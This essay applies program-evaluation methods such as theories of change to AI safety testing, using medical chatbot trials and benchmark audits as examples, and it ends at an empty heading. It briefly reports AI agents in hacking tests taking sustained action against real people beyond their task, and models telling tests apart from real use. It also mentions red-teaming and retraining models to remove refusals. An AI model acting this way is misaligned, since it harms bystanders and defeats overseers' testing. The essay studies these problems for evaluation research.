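# What program evaluation science offers to AI safety evaluation practice

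## What program evaluation and AI safety evaluation each study

Program evaluation is the systematic study of whether, how and why an organised effort to change something works. The effort might be a job-training scheme, a new mathematics curriculum or a mental health clinic's outpatient service. Evaluators use social research methods to answer practical questions. The textbook chapter *An Overview of Program Evaluation* lists the usual ones: how big the problem is, whom the program should reach and whether it reaches them, whether staff provide the intended services, whether those services do any good, and whether the benefits are worth the money.

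AI safety evaluation is younger and narrower than program evaluation. Its practitioners test AI systems for potential harms, often before release, and mostly by examining a model's output in isolation. But people use these systems in clinics, schools and offices, where program evaluators have spent some sixty years studying how good ideas fail. Their methods may therefore add something to AI safety testing.

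### An apple a day

In *The Essence of Program Theory*, Funnell and Rogers use an invented program, An Apple a Day, to explain the central difficulty of evaluation. Staff give each participant seven apples a week, hoping to keep them healthy. An evaluator assigns some people to receive apples and others to a waiting list, then later compares the two groups' health. Suppose the sample is large, the health measures are sound, and the groups turn out equally healthy.

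The apple group may have shown no improvement because nobody ate the apples that were delivered, or because the apples were too small or unripe, so the result does not show that apples do not improve health. Evaluators call a study like this a black box evaluation because it records only what went in and what came out. A positive result would also be hard to use, because another town would not know which details of the program mattered and would have to copy them all.

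The way out is a theory of change (Funnell and Rogers say "program theory"): an explicit account of the steps by which people expect an activity to lead to a result, with the assumptions behind each step. One theory for the apples is that delivery puts fresh fruit in the house, people eat it, their vitamin C levels rise, and their health improves. An evaluator who collects data at every step can see where the chain broke. Funnell and Rogers set out the possible patterns:

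| Apples delivered | Apples eaten | Vitamin C raised | Health improved | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | Implementation failure |
| Yes | No | No | No | Engagement or adherence failure |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Theory failure, early in the chain |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Theory failure, later in the chain |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Consistent with the theory |
| Yes | Yes | Mixed | Mixed | Partial theory failure: works in some contexts |
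| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Theory failure: a different causal path |

An implementation failure occurs when staff don't carry out a program's idea properly, so the result doesn't show whether the idea is any good. A theory failure occurs when they do carry it out and it doesn't work. A program that delivers apples that people don't eat is harder to classify. The delivery staff did their job, but the study never tested whether eating apples helps. Funnell and Rogers treat this as a fault in the program's theory of how to change people's habits. An AI safeguard can fail in the same way if it warns someone who does nothing about it.

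The bottom row matters to anyone who wants to copy a success. If health improves but vitamin C levels don't, the benefit may come from quercetin, a chemical in apple skin, or from people eating apples instead of potato chips and doughnuts. Where apples are scarce, the substitute depends on the cause. Other fruit would work if the cause is vitamin C, red onions would work if it is quercetin, and any low-calorie snack might work if apples help by replacing chips and doughnuts.

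Evaluators also separate outputs from outcomes. An output is what an activity directly produces, such as apples delivered to people. An outcome is the change that follows, such as better health. Authors draw the line in slightly different places, and Funnell and Rogers label eating an output in a diagram but an intermediate outcome in the text. The distinction still helps evaluators avoid the common mistake of reporting the number of deliveries as if it measured health.

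An outcome evaluation studies what changed because of the program, compared with what would have happened without it. People on the waiting list provide the comparison. A process evaluation studies what happened during delivery and why. For example, evaluators would find out who was home when the apples arrived and what happened to the apples afterwards. Evaluators also measure fidelity, the degree to which delivery matched the design.

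### How the field came to care about the steps in between

Trials of this sort date back to at least the 1700s, when a British naval captain noticed that sailors on Mediterranean ships, whose rations included citrus fruit, did not get scurvy. He made half his crew eat limes and left the other half on their regular diet. The limes prevented scurvy, but *An Overview of Program Evaluation* notes that the practice took about 50 years to spread.

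Program evaluation became an industry in the 1960s, when the Johnson administration's War on Poverty and Great Society programs spent large sums to address unemployment, crime, urban decay and medical care. Officials set up many of these programs in a hurry and implemented many of them badly. The evaluations that followed tended to find small effects or none. By 1978 the sociologist Peter Rossi had proposed an "Iron Law" that the expected value of any measured effect of a social program is zero.

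Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan quoted that law in a 1993 letter to the president's chief economic adviser about a $930 million "family preservation" program. He supported the program but disputed her assurance that data showed it would have an effect. He cited a randomised experiment in Illinois, with about 1,600 families, that tested services meant to keep children out of foster care and similar placements. Placements rose slightly, but the difference vanished once the analysts allowed for variation between cases and sites.

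The psychologist Donald Campbell wanted governments to learn from such disappointments by treating reforms as experiments. *Methods for the Experimenting Society* (Campbell, 1991), which he wrote for two talks in 1971, proposed that a few social scientists become methodologists for a society that would test its policies this way.

A well-run experiment can show that a program failed without showing why. Carol Weiss, who wrote one of the field's first textbooks in 1972, urged evaluators to state the theory behind a program and test each link in it. Huey-tsyh Chen, working with Rossi, developed this into what they called theory-driven evaluation. Evaluators were slow to adopt the approach. Chen's *Method and Theory in Program Evaluation* cites a 1985 review of 175 published evaluations, most of which had no prior theory built into them.

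Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley took the argument further in 1997 with realist evaluation, which examines what works, for whom, in what circumstances and why. The retrospective *Theory-Based Evaluation* recounts their best-known example, closed-circuit television in car parks. Cameras might cut car theft because police catch and remove thieves, or because thieves see the cameras and stay away. A realist evaluator writes each possibility as a context-mechanism-outcome configuration, a testable statement that an intervention triggers a given response in a given context and that this response produces a given outcome.

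Implementation science developed alongside this work, mainly in health research. It studies how interventions that work in trials enter routine use, and why they often fail there. A program evaluator usually asks whether a particular program worked, while an implementation scientist may take an intervention's benefit as proven and ask how to get an ordinary clinic to deliver the intervention.

### What AI safety evaluators test

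The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University divides AI safety evaluations into those that examine only a model's outputs and those that examine its effects on people, decisions and connected systems. The first kind, called model-level evaluations, score what a model produces in response to fixed inputs, apart from its users and setting. In practice, evaluators ask four kinds of question, not all of which fit neatly into one of CSET's categories.

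Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something harmful at all. For biology, a tester might check whether a chatbot gives correct answers about virulence factors or the protocols of particular virology experiments. Many of these tests are benchmarks, standard sets of questions with fixed grading rules that make models easy to compare. A high score shows that the model can supply the information, but not whether a would-be attacker could have found it on the internet.

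Evaluations of behavioural tendencies test what a model does when it has some latitude, such as whether it deceives or goes beyond its instructions. A model can be capable of something it doesn't tend to do, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports capability and tendency separately in its comparison of ten leading models. The difference matters because a test of capability can also expose a tendency, as one did by accident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. The institute had given AI agents internet access to test their hacking ability, and in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people, beyond anything the task called for. Staff paused the highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened their controls, and resumed most testing around the start of October, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating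 dangerous capabilities* (2026).

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, such as a refusal trained into the model, a filter on its answers, or a person who reviews them. Evaluators test how robust safeguards are mainly by red-teaming, in which testers try to get past them and extract what the model should withhold. CSET counts this as a contextual evaluation because the testers' skill and persistence affect the result. Red teams usually target the model and its filters, however, and a team that fails to break these learns little about a human reviewer who checks the answers afterward.

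Uplift studies are the AI safety evaluations closest to program evaluation. They are experiments that measure how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task by comparing people with and without access. Researchers may test whether access lowers the barrier to misuse by helping novices work faster, or raises the ceiling on harm by making the result more dangerous. Unlike benchmarks, uplift studies have human participants, so they can also show how much people's expertise matters. CSET cites a study of biological attack planning in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect success than access to a language model.

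All of these tests measure proxies for harm, because nobody will stage a biological attack to see whether a chatbot helps. They also share an old problem in social research called reactivity, in which observation or testing itself changes behaviour. Social scientists know it as the Hawthorne effect, a term from experiments on worker productivity at Western Electric. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science, finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

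### Who runs the tests and what depends on them

Developers test their own models, and the results help them decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. However, testing a model before release cannot determine whether its safeguards will work in daily use.

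In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) find that static benchmarks are used in release criteria, marketing material, procurement guidelines and public policy debates, although they consider such benchmarks a poor guide to how deployed systems perform.

Outside the AI companies, the UK institute is among the most established testers. It examines leading models before release, and other national institutes and independent evaluators use its open-source testing software, Inspect. Firms such as Apollo Research and Faculty AI have developed around the institute. But it has no legal power to compel a company to hand over a model, so developers could cut off its access in September 2026. The White House had reportedly asked them to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after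 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers and would rather help the industry work out good practice and technical standards.

The United States has a different arrangement, which is also voluntary. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides, based on the results, which models count as "covered frontier models" (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The government then asks developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them.

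In August, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that officials had settled the details of the voluntary tests, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The framework was not made public, and in mid-October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers. Outsiders therefore could not judge what passing the tests would mean.

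### Two things to treat as a program

The tools of program evaluation need a program to work on, and AI safety offers two candidates.

An evaluator can study an AI system deployed together with its safeguards. This means studying the whole workflow, the sequence of human and technical steps through which an AI output is produced, checked and acted on. Suppose a health chatbot has a safeguard that flags emergencies to a nurse, who contacts the user and urges them to seek care. A model-level test can establish whether the software flags the right messages, but not whether people in danger get care in time, which is the outcome that justifies the safeguard. The nurse may not see the flag, the user may not answer, or the user may answer but decide to wait until morning.

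Some AI researchers have begun to work this way. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) describe how an organisation can work out what to measure before it tests a tool in its own setting, using a procedure modelled on theories of change. Their example is software that ranks job applicants. Its scores may influence a recruiter, but so may an application's position at the top of the screen, especially when the recruiter is short of time. Measuring the model alone would not detect this effect of position.

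The other candidate is the safety-testing regime, meaning the institutes, company teams, access agreements and release rules through which tests are supposed to make AI safer. This too is an organised effort to change something. Its inputs are staff, computing power and access to models, and its outputs are scores, reports and lists of flaws. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the UK institute highly effective, citing the dozens of vulnerabilities it has identified, the spread of its tools and its success in recruiting technical talent. These are real achievements, but nearly all are outputs or inputs. To know whether the regime works, an evaluator would have to find out whether developers fixed the flaws, whether any release decision changed, and whether fewer people came to harm. The 17 days without access raise a question of implementation, because even a well-designed test can't protect anyone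 if nobody can run it.

Using AI to assist evaluators is a separate line of research from both candidates. For instance, *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents tools that help researchers turn a vague concept such as "fairness" into something measurable. In that work AI helps design the evaluation, whereas in the emergency-flag example evaluators study the chatbot, the nurse and the arrangements between them.

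## What safety tests of the model alone leave unmeasured

In February 2026, Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a randomised study that tested the same chatbots both alone and with members of the public using them. The results differed greatly.

Doctors wrote scenarios covering ten medical conditions. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, and in another a new mother feels constantly out of breath. The researchers gave the scenarios directly to three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They also randomly assigned 1,298 people either to consult one of these models about a scenario or to use another method, usually a search engine. Each person had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as see a family doctor or go to hospital.

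*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models alone identified the condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The models chose the right next step about 56% of the time alone, and their users about 44%, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. People who used search engines did better than those with chatbots at naming the condition, getting it right more than 40% of the time.

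The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes three causes. Users often didn't know which details the model needed. Small changes in wording produced very different answers. Many replies mixed good advice with bad, and users struggled to tell them apart. Science News describes two participants who told GPT-4o about symptoms of the same kind of bleeding in the brain. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the chatbot advised immediate care. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and the chatbot suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient.

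The models had the medical knowledge, but something in the conversation kept people from using it. In the terms of *An Apple a Day*, the apples arrived but people didn't eat them. A benchmark of medical knowledge would have missed this failure.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence about today's chatbots. Its participants acted out written scenarios, and someone with a real headache may describe it better or worse than someone pretending to have one. The models were the best available in late 2024 and are now about two years old.

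*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated with 2026 models) reports a newer trial, with doctors rather than patients. In it, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote treatment plans for six difficult cases. They used conventional resources for two cases, could chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything for the other two. Access to AI improved the plans, but the assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone. The chat transcripts show that this was because physicians often left out appropriate recommendations GPT-5.4 had made. If they had adopted everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. They averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case.

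The scoring probably exaggerates the physicians' shortfall. Plans lost points for any recommended action they didn't state, including follow-up and counselling, which a busy doctor may leave implied. Even so, the pattern resembles the Oxford one. The model was much stronger and its users were experts, but its high score still didn't carry over to them.

### The argument that model tests cannot be enough

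Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) put the point in general form in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. ("Alignment" here means roughly that a system behaves as people intend.) They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model itself, meaning the numerical weights that training produces. S is the scaffolding, which is whatever a developer builds around the model: standing instructions, memory, document retrieval, tools and the user interface. C is the context, including who the users are, what task they have and who oversees the work.

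Suppose two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. The first passes each question to the model and returns the first reply. The second instructs the model to ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The clinics have the same M but different S, so they get different behaviour from the same weights. A test of M gives both clinics the same score, so it can't be used to tell which is safer. In statistical terms, B is not identifiable from M, so no amount of data about M can determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

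This is logically correct but doesn't prove much on its own, because it would hold for any function of three inputs, even one in which two of them barely matter. The time a kettle takes to boil depends partly on altitude, for example, but nobody minds that manufacturers test kettles in one place. We can only learn how much S and C affect the result by measuring it. The Oxford study suggests that they affect it a great deal for medical advice.

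Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that anyone making a claim about alignment state which of four levels their evidence comes from. Model-level evidence concerns what training has put into the weights, and response-level evidence concerns outputs under fixed inputs. (In the wider debate, "model-level evaluation" usually covers both.) Interaction-level evidence concerns whole conversations, and deployment-level evidence concerns a system at work in an organisation with its own rules and reviewers. Some testers already limit their claims in this way. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded comparison of three models on questions about breathing problems, found GPT-5.5 the best, but limits its conclusions to the prompts, configurations, interfaces and period tested and does not extend them to patients using the models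 unsupervised.

### What sixteen benchmarks score

Vishwarupe and colleagues audited sixteen benchmarks to find out what evaluators currently measure. The benchmarks included well-known tests such as TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers. Two trained coders who were not authors read each benchmark's documentation and scored it from 0 to 2 on eight dimensions. A 2 meant that the benchmark explicitly measured the dimension, and a 1 meant partial or incidental coverage. The coders agreed on 120 of 128 scores. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.87.

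Counting up the published scores gives this picture:

| What the benchmark could measure | Benchmarks scoring 1 or 2 | Benchmarks scoring 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the system clarifies unclear requests | 6 | 1 |
| Whether users can steer how it reaches an answer | 1 | 0 |
| Whether it helps users check the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Whether it keeps track of earlier turns | 7 | 4 |
| Whether it builds and repairs shared understanding | 6 | 2 |
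| Who does the work of correcting mistakes | 2 | 1 |
| Whether it adapts to a particular user | 2 | 1 |
| Whether rules, review and authority affect success | 11 | 1 |

The main finding, in the third row, is that no benchmark scored whether a system helps its users check what it tells them, for example by stating its assumptions or pointing to evidence. This omission is directly relevant to the Oxford participants, who couldn't tell good advice from bad. The two coders disagreed only about HELM, a broad test suite. One wanted to give it partial credit, but they settled on 0 because HELM's explanation measures serve researchers rather than users.

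The 11 in the last row is generous. Arena-Hard got its point because its questions originally came from real users, which has little to do with rules or review. Real data also doesn't guarantee a realistic test. WildBench draws on more than a million logged conversations between people and chatbots, but grades a single final response against a checklist.

The audit has limits. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose benchmarks relevant to their argument and took their dimensions largely from research on how people interact with computers. They acknowledge that drawing on a different research tradition would have produced a different audit. Their sample also includes no dedicated test of dangerous capabilities and no red-teaming exercise, so the findings apply more to general-purpose benchmarks than to the tests that safety institutes run before a release.

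Companies that monitor their products in use still need benchmarks, because usage data can make a failure look like a success. Companies collect a great deal of data on clicks, task completion and whether customers come back, but a customer who trusts a wrong answer may finish the task quickly and return the next day.

### How much a few instructions can change

Vishwarupe and colleagues then tested whether scaffolding matters in practice. They gave each of three models 15 medical, legal and technical requests under four sets of standing instructions, producing 180 transcripts. One set made the model a plain chatbot. The others told it to clarify the request first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user check its answer by stating its confidence and assumptions. Twelve requests left out something important. The other three were complete, to test whether the models would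 apply their instructions even where they weren't needed. Two coders scored the transcripts without knowing which instructions had produced them.

These are the average scores, out of 2, for helping the user check the answer to an incomplete request:

| Model | Plain chatbot | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Help user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
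| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The instruction to help users check answers raised Claude's score to the maximum in all twelve transcripts but had no measurable effect on GPT-4o's. Llama scored highest as a plain chatbot, though the differences between its scores could be due to chance. So an evaluator can't assume that a safeguard that works on one model will work on another, and has to test S and M together.

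However, the experiment involved no human users. The coders recorded whether each transcript contained checks and caveats, but nobody knows whether real users would have read them or been helped by them. Each average is based on twelve transcripts, the coders scored only three of the eight dimensions, and the experiment left out context. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that S matters but almost no evidence about C.

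Claude's scores also undermine one of the paper's proposals, that evidence from a lower level sets an upper bound on claims at higher levels. Claude scored 0.42 as a plain chatbot, and a few lines of instruction raised its score to 2.00. A test of the model alone can underestimate a deployed system as well as overestimate it, which matters a good deal when the test measures a dangerous skill.

Hua and colleagues found a similar effect in July 2026 with newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They wrote four cases that open with a vague, harmless-sounding message. In one, a patient says they are throwing up and may have food poisoning, and reveals only later that they have diabetes and have skipped their insulin. Without added instructions, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered a single question in 9 of 12 trials. When they were instructed to ask questions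 first, this fell to zero, and the number of conversations that included a summary the patient could read to a clinician rose from 0 to 10. But the models still didn't reliably ask the right questions. In the vomiting case, only one of the three asked about chronic illness or medication at the start. This was a small demonstration with scripted patients and one run per trial.

Google has tried something comparable with real people. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial, offered to 5,960 adults in the United States, that compared a chatbot with minimal instructions against two structured versions designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and about equally safe. Users of the structured versions more often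 said they felt prepared, but they said this right after the conversation, so the result doesn't show whether their appointments went better.

### Effects that build up along a supply chain

The formula B = f(M, S, C) treats scaffolding as a single item, but in most products it is a collection of parts from different companies. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that these parts change one another's behaviour, and they call the cumulative result a cascade.

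One example is a mental health chatbot that an employer provides for its staff. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late. A third-party AI service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis. This triggers a crisis plan, which goes to a language model, and the model writes a therapeutic reply suited to a crisis. The employee was having a bad afternoon and is now the subject of a formal report.

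Each part may have worked as its maker intended. The database found relevant messages, the classifier responded to worrying text, and the language model followed the plan it received. The fault lies in how the parts were combined, so all three could each pass a separate test.

Neumann and Singh analyse cascades by component and by organisation. Components may add information, change how the model behaves, adapt it to the user, block content or alter how an answer looks. Each component works on what earlier ones pass along, so a filter that performs well on ordinary messages may perform badly on messages to which a database has added text. The model's developer, the firm that built the application and the employer each see and control only their own part of the cascade. If the employee complains, it may be impossible to say who should fix the problem, because nobody can see the message's whole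 path.

Testing the finished product can reveal a problem without identifying its cause. An auditor who treats the mental health chatbot as a black box could notice that it files too many reports but be unable to tell whether the database, the classifier or the plan is causing the problem. The apple program illustrates the same limit of black box evaluation. Publishing the model's weights wouldn't remove this limit, since the other components would stay hidden.

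The cascade is only a concept so far, which Neumann and Singh illustrate with an imagined case. They don't measure how often cascades cause harm, and they leave the methods for tracing them largely to future research. The concept is still a useful warning against treating the sum of separate parts' scores as a safety assessment.

### What model tests do well

None of this makes model-level tests useless, and for some purposes they are the best tests available.

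Tests of the model alone are quick to run and easy to repeat. Wu and colleagues could run 45 language models through their medical benchmark, while the physicians in their study tried only one supplied model. Anyone can rerun a fixed set of questions when a new model comes out and compare the results across companies. A trial with people takes far longer. The Oxford trial's results appeared more than a year after the models it tested had been state of the art.

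Evaluators also need a model-level score to interpret results with users. If the Oxford team had tested only people using chatbots, they would have found poor performance and might reasonably have blamed the models' medical knowledge. They could rule that out because the models, tested alone, identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. A model test measures one factor in how well people do with a chatbot, and evaluators need to measure as many of these factors as they can.

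When a company assesses a model's dangerous capabilities before release, it often needs to know the most that a determined and skilled person could get out of the model. A survey of how ordinary people use the product wouldn't answer that question. Testers can estimate this maximum by giving the model good tools, trying many prompts and retraining it to remove its refusals. The estimate will be too low if they don't try hard enough, and it may also be unreliable because some models can recognise that they are being tested.

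The case for testing the model alone is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Someone who wants to misuse one can run it on their own computer, remove its safeguards and choose their own scaffolding. An evaluator then has no staff, review step or workflow to observe, and the developer can't recall the model after release. For these reasons Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, want developers to test for worst-case misuse before they release the weights, including by deliberately retraining the model to do harm. Such tests don't show whether a novice could turn the model's answers into a weapon, which the biology trials examine with human participants.

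Vishwarupe and colleagues accept most of this. They call model-level tests a useful and often necessary proxy, and object only when people treat the scores as proof that a deployed system is safe.

### Five gaps

Where a model does sit inside a workflow, as in the emergency-flag example, testing it alone leaves five gaps.

1. The tested system differs from the deployed one. Testers often use a developer interface instead of the consumer product, and put questions in a form that no customer would use. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that OpenAI's health chatbot had directed 52% of emergencies to care that was not urgent enough. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined the test in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. It had required the chatbot to pick one of four letters and forbidden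 it to ask questions, and the 52% came from variations on just four cases. When they tried an asthma case of their own on other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 runs if it had to choose a letter and in all 25 if it could answer freely. More natural testing didn't always help the models, though. On the original 60 cases, free-text answers to patient-style messages scored slightly worse than the exam format, at 78.7% against 81.8%. An artificial format can therefore mislead in either direction, and an evaluator can't correct for it by assuming that real use will go better.

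2. Nobody sees what people do with the outputs. They may ignore good advice, as the Oxford participants sometimes did, or follow bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions with the help of a model that was sometimes wrong, which the invitations hadn't mentioned. The help made them more accurate overall, but it also led them to rely on the model when they shouldn't have. A benchmark counts a wrong answer the same way whether a doctor would catch it or act on it.

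3. Evaluators assume that safeguards operate. The test of ChatGPT Health also covered its crisis messages, which are meant to appear when a user mentions suicide. They appeared unpredictably, and more often when the patient had described no specific method than when the patient had described one. Human safeguards can fail less visibly. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that an organisation can keep human review in name while its reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to overrule the machine. They offer no estimate of how common this is.

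4. Averages hide differences between settings. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot and tracked what their physicians did. Physicians prescribed less and ordered more tests, but mainly if they had described themselves as open to patients' input. Among physicians who emphasised their own authority, the effect largely disappeared. An average across all of them would understate the effect in one group and overstate it in the other. A hospital deciding whether to offer the chatbot would need to know which kind of physician it employs.

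5. No stated link joins a score to a decision. Bengio and colleagues want evaluation reports to set out the assumptions that connect a system's behaviour in a test to the risk in the world, along with details of the system and the test environment. Without those assumptions, a number can justify almost anything. Suppose that the software in the emergency-flag example catches 95 of every 100 emergencies (an invented figure). One manager could take that as a reason to launch the chatbot, and another as a reason to hire a second nurse first. Neither could show that the other was wrong, because nobody has written down how many missed emergencies would be too many, or what has to happen after a flag for a patient to be safe.

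## Theories of change for safeguards and for safety tests

A theory of change would help the two managers who drew opposite conclusions from the detector's 95% figure. They could write down each step between the flag and a patient's arrival at hospital, find the step they disagreed about, and check it.

### Working backwards from the harm

In Koleros, Adrien and Tyrrell's essay collection *Theories of Change in Reality* (2024), Burt Perrin advises evaluators to build a theory of change by starting with the impact they want and working back, listing everything that might contribute to it. People who start with their own intervention tend to leave out whatever else affects the result.

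The end point needs careful wording. "Flag every emergency" would be a poor goal for the health chatbot, because the chatbot could achieve it even if every patient stayed at home. Mary Tangelder, another contributor, cites Annie Duke, a former professional poker player, who contrasts climbers who want to reach the top of Everest with climbers who want to reach the top and come back alive. Duke thinks the second goal leads to much better decisions. The harm to prevent with the chatbot is people with medical emergencies staying at home too long, so the goal is that they get care in time.

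An evaluator then asks what has to happen just before that. The user has to decide to seek care, which in this design happens because a nurse contacts them and urges them to go. The nurse must first read a flag, which the software can raise only if the user has typed something that reveals the emergency. The table lists these five steps in forward order, with an assumption and an indicator for each, and the chance that the step happens if all the earlier ones have. All the numbers are invented.

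| Step | Assumption behind it | Chance | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| User mentions the key symptom | People know which symptoms matter, or the chatbot asks | 0.70 | Share of confirmed emergencies in which the symptom appears in the conversation |
| Detector flags it | Real users write roughly as the test messages do | 0.95 | Share of those conversations with a flag |
| Nurse reviews the flag in time | A nurse is on duty and isn't buried in false alarms | 0.80 | Minutes between the flag and its opening |
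| Nurse acts | The nurse trusts the flag and can reach the user | 0.75 | Share of reviewed flags that lead to contact |
| User seeks care | The user believes the nurse and can get to a hospital | 0.85 | Share of contacted users who arrive for care |

The chance that the whole chain works is the product of the five:

0.70 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.339

The safeguard leads to care in 33.9% of emergencies, but someone who tests only the software would report 95%. Both figures are correct. The test messages all contain the key symptom, so the software test covers only the detector's step.

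Out of 1,000 emergencies, 300 users never mention the symptom and the software misses 35 of the other 700. The nurse opens 133 flags too late and takes no action on another 133. Sixty users stay at home despite the nurse's advice. That leaves about 339 people who seek care.

A developer who sees only the model score will probably try to improve the detector. Increasing its success rate from 0.95 to 0.99 would remove four-fifths of its misses but bring the total only to 35.3%, and even a perfect detector would bring it only to 35.7%. Increasing the rate of timely review from 0.80 to 0.95, perhaps by hiring a night nurse, would bring the total to 40.3%.

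These comparisons assume that changing one step doesn't affect the others, but it may. Suppose the developer reaches 0.99 by making the software flag more cases, which gives the nurse more false alarms to review. If this lowers the rate of timely review below about 0.77, fewer people will receive care than with the old detector.

The 33.9% figure also doesn't measure how much good the safeguard does, because some of those 339 people would have gone to hospital without a nurse's call. Evaluators need a comparison group to find out how many.

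### Marking the weakest link

In the invented numbers, the weakest link is the user's mention of the symptom. A link can also be weak because nobody has checked the assumption behind it. Mark Oldenbeuving, writing in the same collection, describes a program in Pakistan that planned radio broadcasts to change how young mothers sought health care. The program assumed that young mothers listened to the radio, but a survey at the start suggested that only a small minority did.

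The assumption that chatbot users will mention the key symptom also looks doubtful, since people in the Oxford study often didn't know which details the model needed. It is the hardest of the five to monitor, because the software raises no flag if a user never mentions the symptom. A company that monitors only its flags would miss these emergencies, which are the largest loss in the chain. An evaluator has to find them some other way, for example by telephoning a random sample of users whose conversations produced no flag, or by checking hospital records with users' consent.

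This link may be fairly easy to strengthen. An evaluator could instruct the chatbot to ask questions first, as Hua and colleagues did, and see whether the 0.70 rises.

### Weiss's two theories

Carol Weiss noticed that evaluators who claimed to test a program's theory had often tested only its delivery, so in her 1997 essay, reprinted in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, she separated implementation theory from programmatic theory. An implementation theory holds that the desired results will follow if staff carry out the program as planned, with enough quality and intensity. A programmatic theory explains how participants' responses to the program produce those results.

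Her example is a contraceptive counselling program that is followed by a fall in pregnancies. Counselling is what the staff do, and the mechanism is how the women who attend respond to it. They may have learned something, the program's existence may have weakened a taboo against family planning, or the sessions may have made the women more assertive with their partners. Counting the sessions wouldn't show which of these happened.

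In the emergency-flag example, the implementation theory covers the middle of the chain, where the software flags a message and the nurse reads the flag and contacts the user. The programmatic theory has to explain what users do next. The table gives an 85% chance that a user who hears from the nurse will seek care, but gives no reason. Users may go because the nurse tells them something they didn't know, or because somebody now expects them to. The company needs to know the reason if it wants to save money by having an automated message contact users instead of the nurse. The message could contain the same information, but users would know that nobody was expecting them to go.

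*Carol Weiss and Program Theory* says that you can test an implementation theory while treating the program as a black box, but you have to look inside to test a programmatic theory. It also reports cases from the writer's own evaluations in which a program's centrepiece did nothing, while participants benefited most from parts its creators had thought unimportant.

Even careful studies can measure a program's implementation without examining how the program is supposed to work. Weiss discusses an evaluation of CATCH, a school program meant to reduce children's risk of heart disease by changing what they ate. The researchers recorded how much of the course teachers completed and how much they changed it, then related this to what pupils knew and what they intended to eat. Weiss admires these measurements, but points out that the study didn't examine the psychological and social changes that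 were supposed to alter the children's behaviour.

She also thought many of the theories evaluators used were simplistic or wrong, because they came from practitioners' assumptions. Ten years later, Patricia Rogers reviewed the field and still found health programs based on the discredited idea that better knowledge changes people's attitudes and then their behaviour. An AI company that relies on a warning under each answer makes much the same assumption.

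Evaluators should therefore expect to revise their first theory of change. Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, examined six published evaluations that had tested a program's theory and found that the original theory was not completely right in any of them. Some of the evaluations had identified unnecessary parts of a program or shown how hard it was to expand a successful pilot.

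### Checking that there is something to evaluate

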